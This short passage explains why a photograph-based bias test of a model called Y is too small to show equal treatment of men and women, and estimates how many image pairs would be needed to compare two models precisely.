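Y's result on the photographs doesn't show that it treats men and women alike, because a test of this size reliably detects only gaps of about nine points or more, three times the size the company cares about. Ranking the two models would also require more photographs. Reducing the margin of error for the difference between them from 5.7 points to two would take about 1,600 photographed pairs. About 830 pairs would be enough if generated counterparts predicted that difference with a correlation of 0.7 and the company could generate a very large number of further scenes.
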